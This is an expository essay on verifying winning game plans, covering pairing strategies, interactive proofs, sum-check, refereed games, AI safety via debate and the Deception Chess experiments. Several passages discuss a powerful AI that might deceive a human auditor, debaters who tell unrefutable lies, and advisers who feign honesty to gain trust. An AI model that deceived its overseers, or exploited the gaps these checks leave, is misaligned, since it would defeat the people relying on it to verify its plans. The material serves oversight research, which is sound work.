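Math with Bad Drawings (2026) calls 5 by 6 a good size for a real game. At that size, White has 41 useful links. After the first move, 20 pairs remain, and there are 1,048,576 ways to choose one link from each. *Maker-Breaker Percolation Games I* credits Gross with the first explicit winning strategy, a pairing he found in 1961, and describes another based on Alfred Lehman's work.

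In this strategy, White begins with the last link in the top row, then divides the useful links into two sets:

- The first set has every horizontal link except four: the first link in row 2, the second in row 3, the third in row 4 and the fourth in row 5.
- The second set has every useful vertical link, the four horizontal links missing from the first set, and White's opening link.

Each set has 21 links and connects every white dot to both sides of the board. The sets share only the link White has already drawn. Graph theorists call such sets spanning trees because they connect everything without forming a loop.

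When Black blocks a link, one set splits into two pieces. The other set still connects everything, so it must contain a link between those pieces. White draws that link and adds it to the broken set to reconnect it. *How to see the forest despite the trees* (2025) gives this rule for a more general game by Claude Shannon, played on any network.

The invariant is that both sets connect everything and share only links White has drawn. Each exchange adds one link to the shared part, so after at most 20 exchanges the two sets are identical and White has drawn every link in them. To check the strategy on this board, a verifier only has to confirm that the two original sets connect everything.

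### A proof that supplies no plan

Hex looks similar to Bridg-It, and pairing works on a small board. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (Casco, Pacifico and Sanhueza, 2026) gives a strategy for the 3 × 3 board in which the first player starts in the centre. Either of two empty cells would then connect the centre to the left side, and either of two others would connect it to the right. If the opponent takes one cell of a pair, the first player takes the other.

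Nobody knows a pairing like this for large boards. Nash's proof that the first player can win covers boards of any size, and Lagarias and Sleator present it in *Who Wins Misère Hex?* A full Hex board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so there are no draws, and one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then put a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow the second player's strategy, reflected to suit her own sides. If the strategy requires a move where she already has a stone, she plays somewhere else and ignores the new stone instead. An extra stone can't hurt her, so she wins. But the players can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy and the first player must have one.

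This "strategy-stealing" argument covers every reply on every board, but it doesn't show the first player how to win, because the strategy she would steal doesn't exist. A verifier can't use it to check a policy or to confirm a planner's claim that a particular opening wins on a large board. Demaine and Hearn list finding an efficient description of a winning strategy as an open problem.

In misère Hex, the player who completes a chain loses. Lagarias and Sleator proved that the first player can win when the board has an even number of cells per side, and the second player when the number is odd. Their proof doesn't provide a strategy. For even boards, Ron Evans also proved that the first player can win by starting in an acute corner, but his result doesn't show how to continue.

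Explicit strategies for ordinary Hex take more work to find. In 2013, Jakub Pawlewicz and Ryan Hayward used computer search to solve every opening on the 9 × 9 board and one on the 10 × 10 board. On the 11 × 11 board, *On 3-terminal positions in Hex* (2025) describes explicit winning strategies for a player who starts with two stones instead of one. Its proof for a new pair of starting stones divides the problem into simpler positions, and a Hex program solves some of them.

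Casco and his co-authors prove, without an exhaustive computer search, that the first player on the 5 × 5 board can guarantee a winning chain of at most seven stones, and that no strategy can guarantee a shorter one. For the second claim, they group the possible openings and use small patterns of paired cells to show how the opponent can prevent a shorter chain.

### When every reply fits in a table

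In a matrix game, both sides choose at the same time and a table lists every payoff. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses a game about defending two targets. Suppose a defender divides three guards, with strengths 1, 2 and 3, between a left gate and a right gate. An attacker of strength 3 picks one gate, and the stronger side at that gate wins a point from the other. A coin toss decides a tie on the left, and the defender wins a tie on the right.

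The defender's average payoff depends on how much strength is at the left gate:

| Strength at the left gate | Attack on the left | Attack on the right |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Exactly 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less than 3 | −1 | 1 |

Any predictable choice leaves the defender with an average of zero at best. A mixed strategy, which chooses at random with fixed probabilities, can do better. Suppose the defender uses the first row a third of the time and the second row two-thirds of the time. The average payoff is:

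- against an attack on the left, ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × 0 = ⅓
- against an attack on the right, ⅓ × (−1) + ⅔ × 1 = ⅓

The strategy therefore guarantees an average of ⅓. In a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, this check takes about *mn* multiplications. The check also covers an attacker who chooses at random, because the result is then an average of the column results.

Finding the best mixed strategy takes more work. The defender has to choose probabilities *p*₁, ..., *p*ₘ that make the guarantee *v* as large as possible, subject to one condition for each column *j*:

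*p*₁*a*₁ⱼ + *p*₂*a*₂ⱼ + ... + *p*ₘ*a*ₘⱼ ≥ *v*

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is the payoff in row *i* and column *j*, and the probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. This is a linear program, and known algorithms solve it in time polynomial in the size of the table.

The attacker's best strategy can prove that the defender's is optimal. If the attacker chooses the left gate two-thirds of the time, the three rows give the defender averages of ⅓, ⅓ and −⅓. No defence can average more than ⅓ against this attack, and the defender's strategy guarantees ⅓. The attacker's problem is the "dual" of the defender's linear program. By the minimax theorem, the highest average the defender can guarantee always equals the lowest average the attacker can hold the defender to, so every matrix game has a pair of optimal strategies that serves as a certificate. Checking both strategies takes about 2*mn* multiplications.

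Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in generic games, knowing one side's optimal strategy makes the other's easier to compute. A game is generic if no strategy that mixes *k* options has more than *k* best replies among the opponent's individual options. Almost all payoff tables meet this condition.

Their method starts by finding which columns do the most damage to the defender's optimal strategy. The attacker's optimal strategy uses only those columns, and it gives the same average against every row the defender uses. In the example, if the attacker chooses left with probability *q* and right with probability *r*, the two rows in use give:

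*q* − *r* = *v*, *r* = *v*, and *q* + *r* = 1

The solution is *q* = ⅔, *r* = ⅓ and *v* = ⅓. (This table isn't strictly generic, because two rows do equally well against an attack on the right, but the method still works.)

A checker who receives only the defender's strategy can therefore work out the other half of the certificate by solving linear equations. Finding a strategy from scratch also takes polynomial time. Dividing the work among many processors can dramatically speed up solving the equations, but theorists suspect it can't do the same for finding a strategy. Mattsson and colleagues use this result to show that an AI that gives everyone the same advice can't always help defenders find their best strategy without also helping equally capable attackers find theirs.

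### When the table is too long to write

These methods are fast relative to the size of the table, but the table can be enormous. With 50 guards, there are 2^50 ways to divide them between the two gates, or about 10^15. Suppose the attacker's strength is half the guards' total, and he claims that choosing each gate half the time holds the defender to an average of zero. A deployment with unequal strengths at the two gates gives an average of zero, but one with equal strengths gives ½, so the claim is true only if the guards can't be divided into two groups of equal strength.

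Deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums is NP-complete, so checking the attacker's claim that no such division exists is coNP-complete. A single equal division would refute the claim. A defender's strategy that mixes two deployments is still easy to check, because the attacker has only two possible replies.

A game with turns can also be written as a table, with one row for each complete White strategy and one column for each complete Black strategy. For the mate in two with 18,000 final positions, the table would have about 10^31 rows and 10^39 columns, so searching the positions directly is much easier.

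### What the easy cases have in common

In Nim and Bridg-It, a single reply can always restore the invariant after the opponent's move. This depends on details of the rules. Demaine and Hearn report that Shannon's game is solvable in polynomial time when players claim links, but PSPACE-complete when they claim points, as in Hex, or when the links have directions. Blocking one link breaks a spanning tree into two pieces, which one new link can reconnect, but taking a point removes all its links and may leave many pieces.

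The easy cases also have short proofs for whichever side wins. In Nim, the XOR of the pile sizes identifies the winner. In a matrix game, each side's optimal strategy proves that the other can't do better. In one version of Shannon's game, Black moves first and White must connect every point. If the network contains two spanning trees with no link in common, they prove that White wins. Otherwise, a theorem by William Tutte and Crispin Nash-Williams guarantees that the points can be divided into groups with too few links between them. For example, if only five links run between four groups, Black can take three and leave White with two, but White needs at least three to connect the groups.

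Unless NP equals PSPACE, no PSPACE-complete game has short certificates for all its won positions. Even when a position has a short certificate, someone still has to find it. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is in NP, like Sudoku, because the proof itself is the certificate.

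## Can a weak checker confirm a winning plan by questioning a stronger player?

The limits on short certificates apply only when the checker reads them without asking questions. A checker who can question the planner can confirm much more, even if the planner is far stronger and the checker doesn't trust him.

In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim and a verifier questions him before deciding whether to accept it. The prover may have any amount of computing power. The verifier has to finish in polynomial time, but she can toss coins to choose her questions.

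### Questions the prover can't predict

*Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, gives a simple example. The prover claims that two networks of points and links have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. With 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10^18 relabellings, too many for the verifier to try. Instead, she secretly tosses a coin to pick one network, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one it is.

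A powerful enough prover can always tell which network the shuffled copy came from if the two networks differ. If they don't, the copy could have come from either, so the prover can only guess, and a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of passing all 20 rounds.

An interactive proof must be complete and sound. It is complete if an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. It is sound if no prover, however powerful or dishonest, has more than a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

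Without the coin flips, questioning would add nothing, because the prover could work out all the questions in advance and write down his answers as an ordinary certificate.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s. A few years later, researchers still didn't know whether these were much more powerful than written proofs. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, that changed in December 1989. On 13 December, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a prover can convince a verifier of the result of a count, such as the number of solutions to a Boolean formula. On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended their method to every problem in PSPACE. His paper *IP = PSPACE* (1992) proves that PSPACE equals IP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs.

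The result is surprising because a weak verifier is a poor substitute for a clever opponent. In the earlier halving game, where White and Black argue about a long computation, Black has to know which half to doubt. A verifier who picked halves at random for 20 rounds might have only a one in a million chance of reaching the false step. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *IP = PSPACE*, base their proof of Shamir's theorem on a randomised version of this game. Random questions work only if a false claim fails at almost every point the verifier might test.

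### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sum-check protocol, which comes from Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, achieves this with polynomials. Take the polynomial

*g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*

and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 3 over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the claim is true. With 100 variables there would be 2^100 values, and the verifier couldn't add them up, but the protocol would need only 100 rounds.

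All the arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. The verifier can therefore test *x* and *y* at any value from 0 to 16, even though the sum uses only 0 and 1.

1. The prover sends *s*(*X*) = *X* + 1, which he says is *g*(*X*, 0) + *g*(*X*, 1). The verifier checks that *s*(0) + *s*(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
2. She picks a random value for *X*, say 5. Since *s*(5) = 6, the prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 6.
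3. He sends 5 − 4*Y*, which he says is *g*(5, *Y*). She checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 5 + 1 = 6.
4. She picks a random value for *Y*, say 3. The prover's polynomial gives 5 − 12 = −7, which is 10 modulo 17. She works out *g*(5, 3) = 5 + 3 − 15 herself, also gets 10, and accepts.

The verifier has evaluated *g* only once, at a point that isn't even part of the sum.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. He can't send *X* + 1, because the verifier would see that it adds up to 3, so he has to send something else, such as 2*X* + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. The verifier accepts only straight lines at this stage, since *g* contains no higher power of *x*. Two different lines meet in at most one point, even modulo 17, so the false line agrees with the true one at no more than 1 of the 17 values she might pick.

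These two lines meet only at *X* = 0. If the verifier picks 5, the prover has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) is 11, when it is really 6. In the next round, he has at most a 1 in 17 chance of escaping detection, so the total probability that his lie goes undetected is at most 2/17.

The prover must send each polynomial before he learns which value the verifier will pick. If he knew she would pick 5, he could send 11 − *X*. It adds up to 4, as he claimed, and equals 6 at *X* = 5, as the true polynomial does.

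A larger modulus makes cheating much less likely to succeed. The software in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (Couillard, Czerner and colleagues, 2023) uses the prime 2^61 − 1. With that modulus, the chance of a false sum going undetected in this example would be less than one in 10^18.

### From sums to games

To apply this method to a game, we write 1 for a win by White and 0 for a loss. Let *f*(0) and *f*(1) be the results after a player chooses move 0 or move 1. If Black chooses, White needs to win in both cases, so "for every" becomes the product *f*(0) × *f*(1). If White chooses, she needs only one win, so "there is" becomes *f*(0) + *f*(1) − *f*(0) × *f*(1).

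In the formula game from earlier, White has a winning *z* unless *x* and *y* are both 0, so the result before she chooses *z* is *x* + *y* − *xy*, the same polynomial as in the sum. The prover claims that the whole game has the value 1:

| Quantifier | Polynomial from the prover | Verifier's check | Her random choice | What the prover must show next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is an *x* | *X* | 0 + 1 − 0 × 1 = 1 | *X* = 5 | The value at *x* = 5 is 5 |
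| For every *y* | 5 − 4*Y* | 5 × 1 = 5 | *Y* = 3 | The value at *x* = 5, *y* = 3 is 10 |

Further rounds handle *z* in the same way. All three variables then have random values, and the verifier calculates the formula's three brackets herself.

Multiplying *f*(0) by *f*(1) can double the highest power of every remaining variable. After 100 quantifiers the powers could reach 2^100, and the polynomials would be too long to send. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, we can replace *x*² and every higher power by *x* without changing the result of any real play of the game, where every variable is 0 or 1.

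This changes the values elsewhere, since at *x* = 5, *x*² is 25, or 8 modulo 17. The verifier therefore needs an extra round for each variable whose powers are reduced. In that round, the prover sends the polynomial *p*(*X*) from before the reduction, with the other variables fixed. The reduced version is the straight line through *p*(0) and *p*(1). The verifier checks that this line has the value the prover claimed at the current *X*, then picks a new random *X* and continues with *p*. A formula with 100 variables may need thousands of these extra rounds, but each is short.

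To use the protocol for Hex or Othello, someone first has to translate the rules into a formula. The formula's variables encode the moves, and its conditions describe which moves are legal and who has won.

### What the verifier can confirm, and what she learns

If the planner gives only a single move, the prover has to show that the resulting position is a win. In Hex and Othello, the prover can do this for any won position on a board of any size. Generalised chess is different because games can last exponentially long. If every won position in generalised chess had an interactive proof with one prover, PSPACE would equal EXPTIME.

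The prover may know a full strategy tree but doesn't have to send it. A winning tree exists exactly when the position is won, and the verifier can confirm that the position is won without reading the tree.

If the planner hands over a policy and the game has polynomial length, sum-check is enough. The prover and checker define a polynomial that is 1 for each list of Black replies that beats the policy and 0 for each list that doesn't, and the prover shows that the sum is 0. The modulus has to be larger than the number of lists, because modulo 17, for example, a policy with 17 refutations would appear to have none. If the policy is faulty, the same protocol can confirm how many lists of replies beat it. Checking a policy is in PSPACE even for generalised chess, so Shamir's theorem gives an interactive proof for that case too.

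The verifier learns that White can win, but not how. She sees only polynomials and remainders, which would mean nothing to a chess player. She could still play perfectly by asking the prover on each of her turns for a move and a proof that it wins. But she would need him until the game ended, and she might understand the position no better afterwards. Bouton's proof for Nim, by contrast, gives its reader a rule for playing.

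A failed proof doesn't refute the plan either, because the prover may have made an arithmetic mistake or refused to cooperate. The verifier needs a separate proof to establish that White can't win.

### The prover's work

The protocol moves the search from the checker to the prover, who can't produce even the first polynomial without knowing who wins after each opening choice. He also has to do more work than an ordinary search program. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues point out in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) that the provers in the original protocols take exponential time even in the best case, typically because they construct the formula's complete truth table.

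*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017; protocol first published in 2008) describes a "doubly efficient" protocol, which limits the work of both the verifier and the honest prover. Earlier work had assumed an all-powerful prover.

Their protocol treats a computation as a circuit, in which each layer combines results from the layer below. A game tree has this form, with the final positions at the bottom and layers of "and" and "or" above them. The prover states the result at the top, and sum-check turns this into a claim about a random combination of the results one layer down. The prover and verifier repeat this step until the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier can check herself.

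The verifier's time grows polynomially with the number of layers and with the logarithm of the circuit's size. It also grows in proportion to the length of the input, which here is the starting position. The prover's time is polynomial in the size of the circuit. (The circuit must also be regular enough for the verifier to work with a short description of it.)

In the tree with eight turns and 35 moves per turn, each turn needs six layers if each gate combines two results. The whole tree then needs 48 layers, plus a few to test the final positions. Two more turns add 12 layers but multiply the work of checking a written strategy by 35. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so we can't tell from it whether the verifier would save any time on a tree this small.

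The prover loses the benefit of pruning because the circuit has to be laid out in advance, so it can't leave out a branch based on what the search found in another. He has to evaluate all 2.25 trillion final positions, about 750,000 times as many as an alpha-beta search that always tries the best move first. This difference doesn't affect the theorem, because the full tree is only about the square of the size of the pruned one, and squaring a polynomial running time keeps it polynomial.

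*Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends doubly efficient proofs to any computation that takes time *T* and uses memory *S*. The prover's time is polynomial in *T*, and the verifier's is polynomial in *S* and 2^√(log *T*). Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions for Othello, and for a search with that many steps, 2^√(log *T*) is only about 220.

Their prover first divides the computation into stretches, as in the halving game. A lie might affect only one stretch, which a random sample would probably miss. The protocol therefore uses checksums and further questions to force a lying prover either to contradict himself or to be wrong about many stretches. It then samples a few stretches.

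The computation can be a pruned search, which needs to remember little more than the current line of play. The prover's work is then polynomial in the search's running time *T*, whatever the size of the full tree. But if that polynomial is *T*², the prover may still do as much work as a search without pruning. A program that stores millions of positions to avoid searching them again also uses a large amount of memory *S*, so the verifier takes longer.

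### Provers built on real solvers

A group at the Technical University of Munich and its collaborators have tried to limit the prover's extra work in practice. They call a protocol competitive with an algorithm if the prover takes at most polynomially longer than the algorithm. Couillard and colleagues built a prover for quantified formulas that uses binary decision diagrams. These diagrams compress a truth table by merging identical parts, much as a game program merges repeated positions. On standard test problems, producing the interactive proof took about 2.8 times as long as computing the diagrams.

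They also tested it on a game about placing dominoes in a line. On one of the two largest instances, they compared their program with PGBDDQ, a solver that writes an ordinary certificate:

| | Interactive proof | Written certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the game and producing the proof | 25 seconds | 81 minutes |
| Data sent to the verifier | 132 MiB | 7,465 MiB |
| Verifier's time | 0.95 seconds | 86 minutes |

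The chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in 1.7 billion. PGBDDQ and its checker are written in Python, a slow language, so only part of the difference in time is due to the interactive method. The difference in the amount of data is harder to attribute to the choice of language.

The group has also worked on proofs that a formula has no solution. Like proofs that a policy wins, these have to cover every case, and they can take up hundreds of tebibytes when written out. The 2024 protocol by Czerner, Esparza and colleagues is competitive with a method from the 1960s, but modern solvers are several orders of magnitude faster than that method.

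*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of proofs, including those that modern techniques produce. In the paper's tests, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary checker, while the provers' overhead was a factor of about 150 compared with a standard solver. However, the protocol needs two provers that can't communicate with each other, and the verifier can't ensure that they don't. The paper therefore recommends the protocol for catching errors, but not for defending against a prover that tries to deceive the verifier.

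### Training a network to be the prover

All of these provers run exact algorithms. The strongest players of chess and Go are neural networks, which might win a game without being able to prove that they can. In *Arithmetic Reinforcement Learning and Certifiable Game Plans*, Stephan Wäldchen suggests training a network both to win and to prove that it can, so that a human auditor could check the plan of a more powerful AI that might be trying to deceive them.

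Game-playing networks often learn to rate a position by taking the maximum rating among the positions the player can reach from it. Wäldchen would replace the maximum of two ratings, *x* and *y*, with *x* + *y* − *xy*. The result is the same if every rating is 0 or 1, but the new expression also works modulo a prime. He would first train a network to predict whether a player can still win, then extend it to predict the coefficients of the polynomials that a verifier asks for. He proposes starting with small games such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Hex.

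The post proposes a research idea and reports no experiments. Wäldchen considers three ways to build the network and isn't satisfied with any of them. He expects a standard network to be hard to train because it would have to learn to multiply polynomials. A network built entirely from squaring operations would represent polynomials whose degree grows exponentially with the number of layers. Tensor networks, a different kind of model, can handle large polynomials of limited degree, but he notes that they depart from how most researchers now build learning systems. He also doesn't know how to extend the method to games of chance, or whether it works if the network sometimes makes mistakes.

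Mistakes may be the most serious of these problems. Suppose a network gets three of the four values in the sum-check example right, but mistakes the 1 at *x* = *y* = 1 for a 0. Its polynomial is then *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which gives 12 at (5, 3) instead of 10, and the verifier rejects. In a larger game, too, the answer to a typical question depends on the results of all the positions at that stage, which is also why the protocol catches liars. A network that misjudged one position in a million could therefore be an excellent player and still fail nearly every proof.

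Other researchers have trained provers for tasks that don't require these polynomials. Gozon and Tian describe "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then prove it to a verifier. People write the verifier by hand and prove that it is sound. If a model convinces the verifier on 95% of inputs, and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, the model is right on at least 94% of inputs. More usefully, the verifier can reject individual wrong answers, whereas a user can't learn from an average score whether the answer she received is right. The notes call the proof of Shamir's theorem "unnatural" for language models, because models that learn from ordinary text can't be expected to produce proofs made of polynomial coefficients.

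*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) compares several protocols in which the verifier is also a neural network. This weaker, trusted network learns to question stronger, untrusted ones. One of the test problems is a small version of the network-comparison task. A trained verifier can work on problems for which nobody has written a checking program, but its soundness has to be measured in experiments. A prover trained specifically to fool it might find a weakness that the experiments missed, as the adversaries did with KataGo.

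### The rules have to be written down exactly

At the end of the protocol, the verifier evaluates a formula for the game's rules at random numbers. If the formula leaves out one legal reply, an honest prover may convince her that White wins, which will be true of the game the formula describes but perhaps not of the real one. More questioning won't expose the error, because both use the same formula. The faulty endgame tables for losing chess show how easily people can get a rare rule wrong.

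The verifier needs a formula or a circuit that she can turn into a polynomial. A program that applies the rules correctly isn't enough unless she can also inspect its workings. A simulator can compute who won a game in which *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, but it can't do so for *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, because those values don't describe a game.

The same applies to a policy that the verifier can play against but not read. Suppose there are 2^100 possible lists of Black replies, and at most one of them beats the policy. A prover who claims that none does can give the same answers whether or not the winning list exists. The verifier can detect the lie only by trying that list herself, and she has time to try only a tiny fraction of the lists. *Lecture Notes 22* cites a formal version of this result from 1987, in which Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed a black box for which some claims that a property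 holds for every input have no interactive proof, no matter how powerful the prover is.

Wäldchen's post assumes that the auditor knows exactly how the environment works and cares only about the result up to a fixed time. He lists four ways most real plans differ from this: events are uncertain, other intelligent agents are involved, the AI may understand the world better than the auditor does, and it is unclear how far ahead to look. He sees a possible way to handle the first two, but offers none for the last two.

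## What changes when two opposing experts argue before the checker?

Suppose two chess players who play perfectly disagree about a position. Alice says White can force checkmate within eight turns, and Bob says White can't. A referee who knows only the rules can settle the dispute by having Alice play White and Bob play Black. Alice was right if she checkmates Bob within eight turns, and otherwise Bob was right.

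With 35 legal moves to choose from each turn, Alice's claim is about a tree with roughly 2.25 trillion final positions, but the referee only checks that eight moves are legal and looks at the last position.

One line of play is enough because the two sides chose its moves against each other. If White can force mate, Alice has a strategy that reaches it whatever Bob plays. If White can't, Bob has a strategy that prevents mate whatever Alice plays. If Alice had written the same eight moves alone, they wouldn't show that White can force mate, because she would have chosen Bob's replies herself.

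The method works for all three forms of plan. If the planner gives a single move, Alice and Bob start from the position after it. Bob would need a counter-strategy with 42,875 lines to refute that move in writing, but he plays only one of those lines in front of the referee. If the planner gives a policy or a strategy tree, Bob only has to name one line of play that defeats it.

This depends on the honest side playing well. Suppose Alice is right about a longer win, but it requires her to find the only winning move 40 times in a row, and she finds each with a probability of 99%. She completes the win only about two-thirds of the time. The referee can't tell from the last position whether the loser had a bad position or played a good one badly. Playing more games helps if Alice's mistakes are random. If she misjudges the same position every time, as KataGo did with ring-shaped groups, the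 referee will keep reaching the wrong verdict.

### Refereed games

Theorists call such a contest a refereed game. *Short Quantum Games* defines it as a game in which two provers with unlimited computing power argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and the verifier acts as referee.

The alternating machine of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer was an early form of this idea. One player chooses at the "there is" steps, the other chooses at the "for every" steps, and both see every move. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) credits Chandra and Stockmeyer with showing that such contests can decide every problem in PSPACE.

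If all messages are public, adding an opposing prover doesn't extend the range of claims a verifier can check beyond what a single prover can establish by answering random questions. But the verifier no longer needs coin tosses or polynomials. One contest also shows whether the claim is true or false, whereas a single prover's failure to prove it leaves the question open.

Generalised chess is still out of reach because a game can last exponentially long, which is more time than the referee has. In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that competing provers can overcome this limit if the referee questions each of them in private. According to *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010), refereed games with private messages can decide exactly the problems in EXPTIME, which include generalised chess.

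Private questions keep a prover from fitting his answers to what his opponent has said. The method still can't decide problems outside EXPTIME, because the contest is a game with hidden information and at most exponentially many lines of play. Known algorithms solve such games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, so a computer can work out in exponential time which prover would win. If the referee can ask each prover only one round of questions (two turns), the method can decide only the problems in PSPACE. As of 2010, the power of the method with three turns, or any larger fixed number, was still unknown.

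### Debate as a way to supervise AI

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using this kind of contest to train AI systems that know more than the people supervising them. Two systems play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question, then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

Their first example is Go. A novice can't judge a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human. But the novice can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from that move and count the score at the end.

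In a debate in ordinary language, each statement takes the place of a move. Asked where the judge should go on holiday, Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists everything that could be said about either place. Each statement has to answer the previous one, and a debater who changes the subject loses.

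If the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and both sides play perfectly, a debate with polynomially many statements can settle the questions in PSPACE, the same class as other open contests. A judge who inspects an answer without a debate can settle only questions in NP.

Debate can also settle questions that don't come from games. Suppose Alice says there are 50,847,534 prime numbers below a billion. As in the halving game about a long computation, Alice splits her total between the two halves of the range, Bob picks a half whose count he disputes, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 30 rounds, the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime.

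Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds. They tested this claim on images of handwritten digits, using as the judge a neural network that could identify a digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two debaters, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, took turns revealing three pixels each. The honest side won on 88.9% of the images, even though it had to beat all nine possible lies. With four pixels instead of six, the judge's accuracy on random pixels was 48.2%, and the honest side won 85.2% of the time.

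In those debates, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could instead win with any wrong digit, the honest side's success with six pixels fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. A chess move proposed without its follow-up is hard to refute for a similar reason, since the player hasn't committed to a reply the opponent can attack.

The debaters chose their pixels by tree search, with 10,000 trial lines per move and full access to the judge, so even a six-pixel debate required a lot of search.

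Irving and his co-authors also consider games too long for the debate. If only 100 statements are allowed, a debater can claim that 100 moves aren't enough to decide the game, and prove it by surviving for 100 moves against an opponent who tries to win quickly. Disputes about random processes are harder to handle, because a liar can choose outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible in combination, and splitting the process in half doesn't expose this.

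They acknowledge that no practical system will play perfectly. They hope that debaters who play almost perfectly will still be honest, but call this "far from a solid argument". They also want the debaters to be equally strong, such as two copies of one network, because a much stronger liar might tell lies the other side can't refute.

### How little the judge has to read

A debate follows only one line, but that line can still be long, and a human judge has limited time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. They call the smallest number that always suffices the debate query complexity.

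For a question of *n* bits, they prove that the judge needs to read only about log *n* bits, up to a constant factor, whenever an efficient debate can settle the question at all. (Their exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a hint of polynomial length that depends only on *n*.)

The proof uses a method called cross-examination:

1. Alice and Bob hold the debate as before.
2. Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would have made to pick the winner. She presents it as a circuit and gives the value of every gate.
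3. Bob accepts the calculation or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs.
4. The judge reads the number of that gate, its value and its two inputs, and checks that one step.

If Alice lost the debate but her calculation outputs a win for her, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct gates would have produced the correct result. With *m* gates, the judge reads log₂ *m* bits to learn which gate Bob picked, plus three more. Suppose a circuit with 1,048,576 gates can check that a chess game followed the rules and ended in mate. The judge then reads 23 bits, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one more.

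No method can do much better. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on what she has read so far, can reach at most 2^*k* different bit positions across all possible debates. If every bit of the question can affect the answer, she must be able to reach all *n* of them, so *k* must be at least log₂ *n*. Letting her toss coins and be wrong a third of the time lowers this bound by only three bits, to log₂ *n* − 3.

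For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a lower bound of around 20 bits that the judge must read. With cross-examination, the number depends on the size of the judge's circuit, and a circuit of *n*² gates, or a trillion, would bring it to 43. Either way, the judge reads very little. However, the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, and it doesn't count the work they do to choose their arguments.

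### A weak player with three advisers

Human experts make mistakes, and a small experiment in 2023 showed how this can confuse a judge. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a weak player, advised by three stronger ones, played against a computer. One adviser wanted the player to win, while the other two wanted the player to lose but pretended to be honest. The organiser, who posts as Zane, meant this to resemble someone asking several AI systems for advice without knowing which to trust. Test games make disagreements about chess easy to referee, but the advisers weren't allowed to play them against each other, on the grounds that nobody can try out a real plan in this way.

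The weak player, Alex, had a rating of very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers were at about 1500 to 1600. Zane, who was also the honest adviser, estimated the computer opponent's rating at 1200 to 1300. Alex and the advisers discussed the moves in a chat room for about two and a half hours.

Alex won, but ended the game 70% confident that one of the liars, Aphyer, was the honest adviser. On move 21, Zane, the actual honest adviser, recommended a queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something safer. Analysis with a chess engine later showed that the worry was justified and the queen move would have been a serious mistake, so Aphyer had helped Alex by accident.

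The participants interpreted the result differently. Zane found it encouraging, but worried that the gap in skill was small and that the liars had spent the first half of the game giving good advice to win trust. Alex found it much easier to judge suggested moves than to think of them, but doubted that this would hold with a larger gap. Aphyer thought he had played his part too badly for the game to be much evidence about a superhuman AI. He had planned to betray Alex late in the game, but the computer collapsed before he got the chance.

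In a second game, a player new to chess had advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and lost. Short of time, the player followed a liar's advice to take a rook, despite the honest adviser's objections, and lost the queen. Zane noted that with this wider gap in skill, the advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead. They argued from general principles instead, which made it harder for the honest adviser to show that he was right. Some readers blamed the loss on the player's trouble with chess notation, while others replied that a confused human is part of what the experiment should test.

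Zane never organised a third game. The two games differed in the player, the advisers, the opponent and the size of the gap, so we can't tell which of these decided the result. *AI debate*, a follow-up from November 2023, tried a faster format in which readers judged a written debate about a single chess position.

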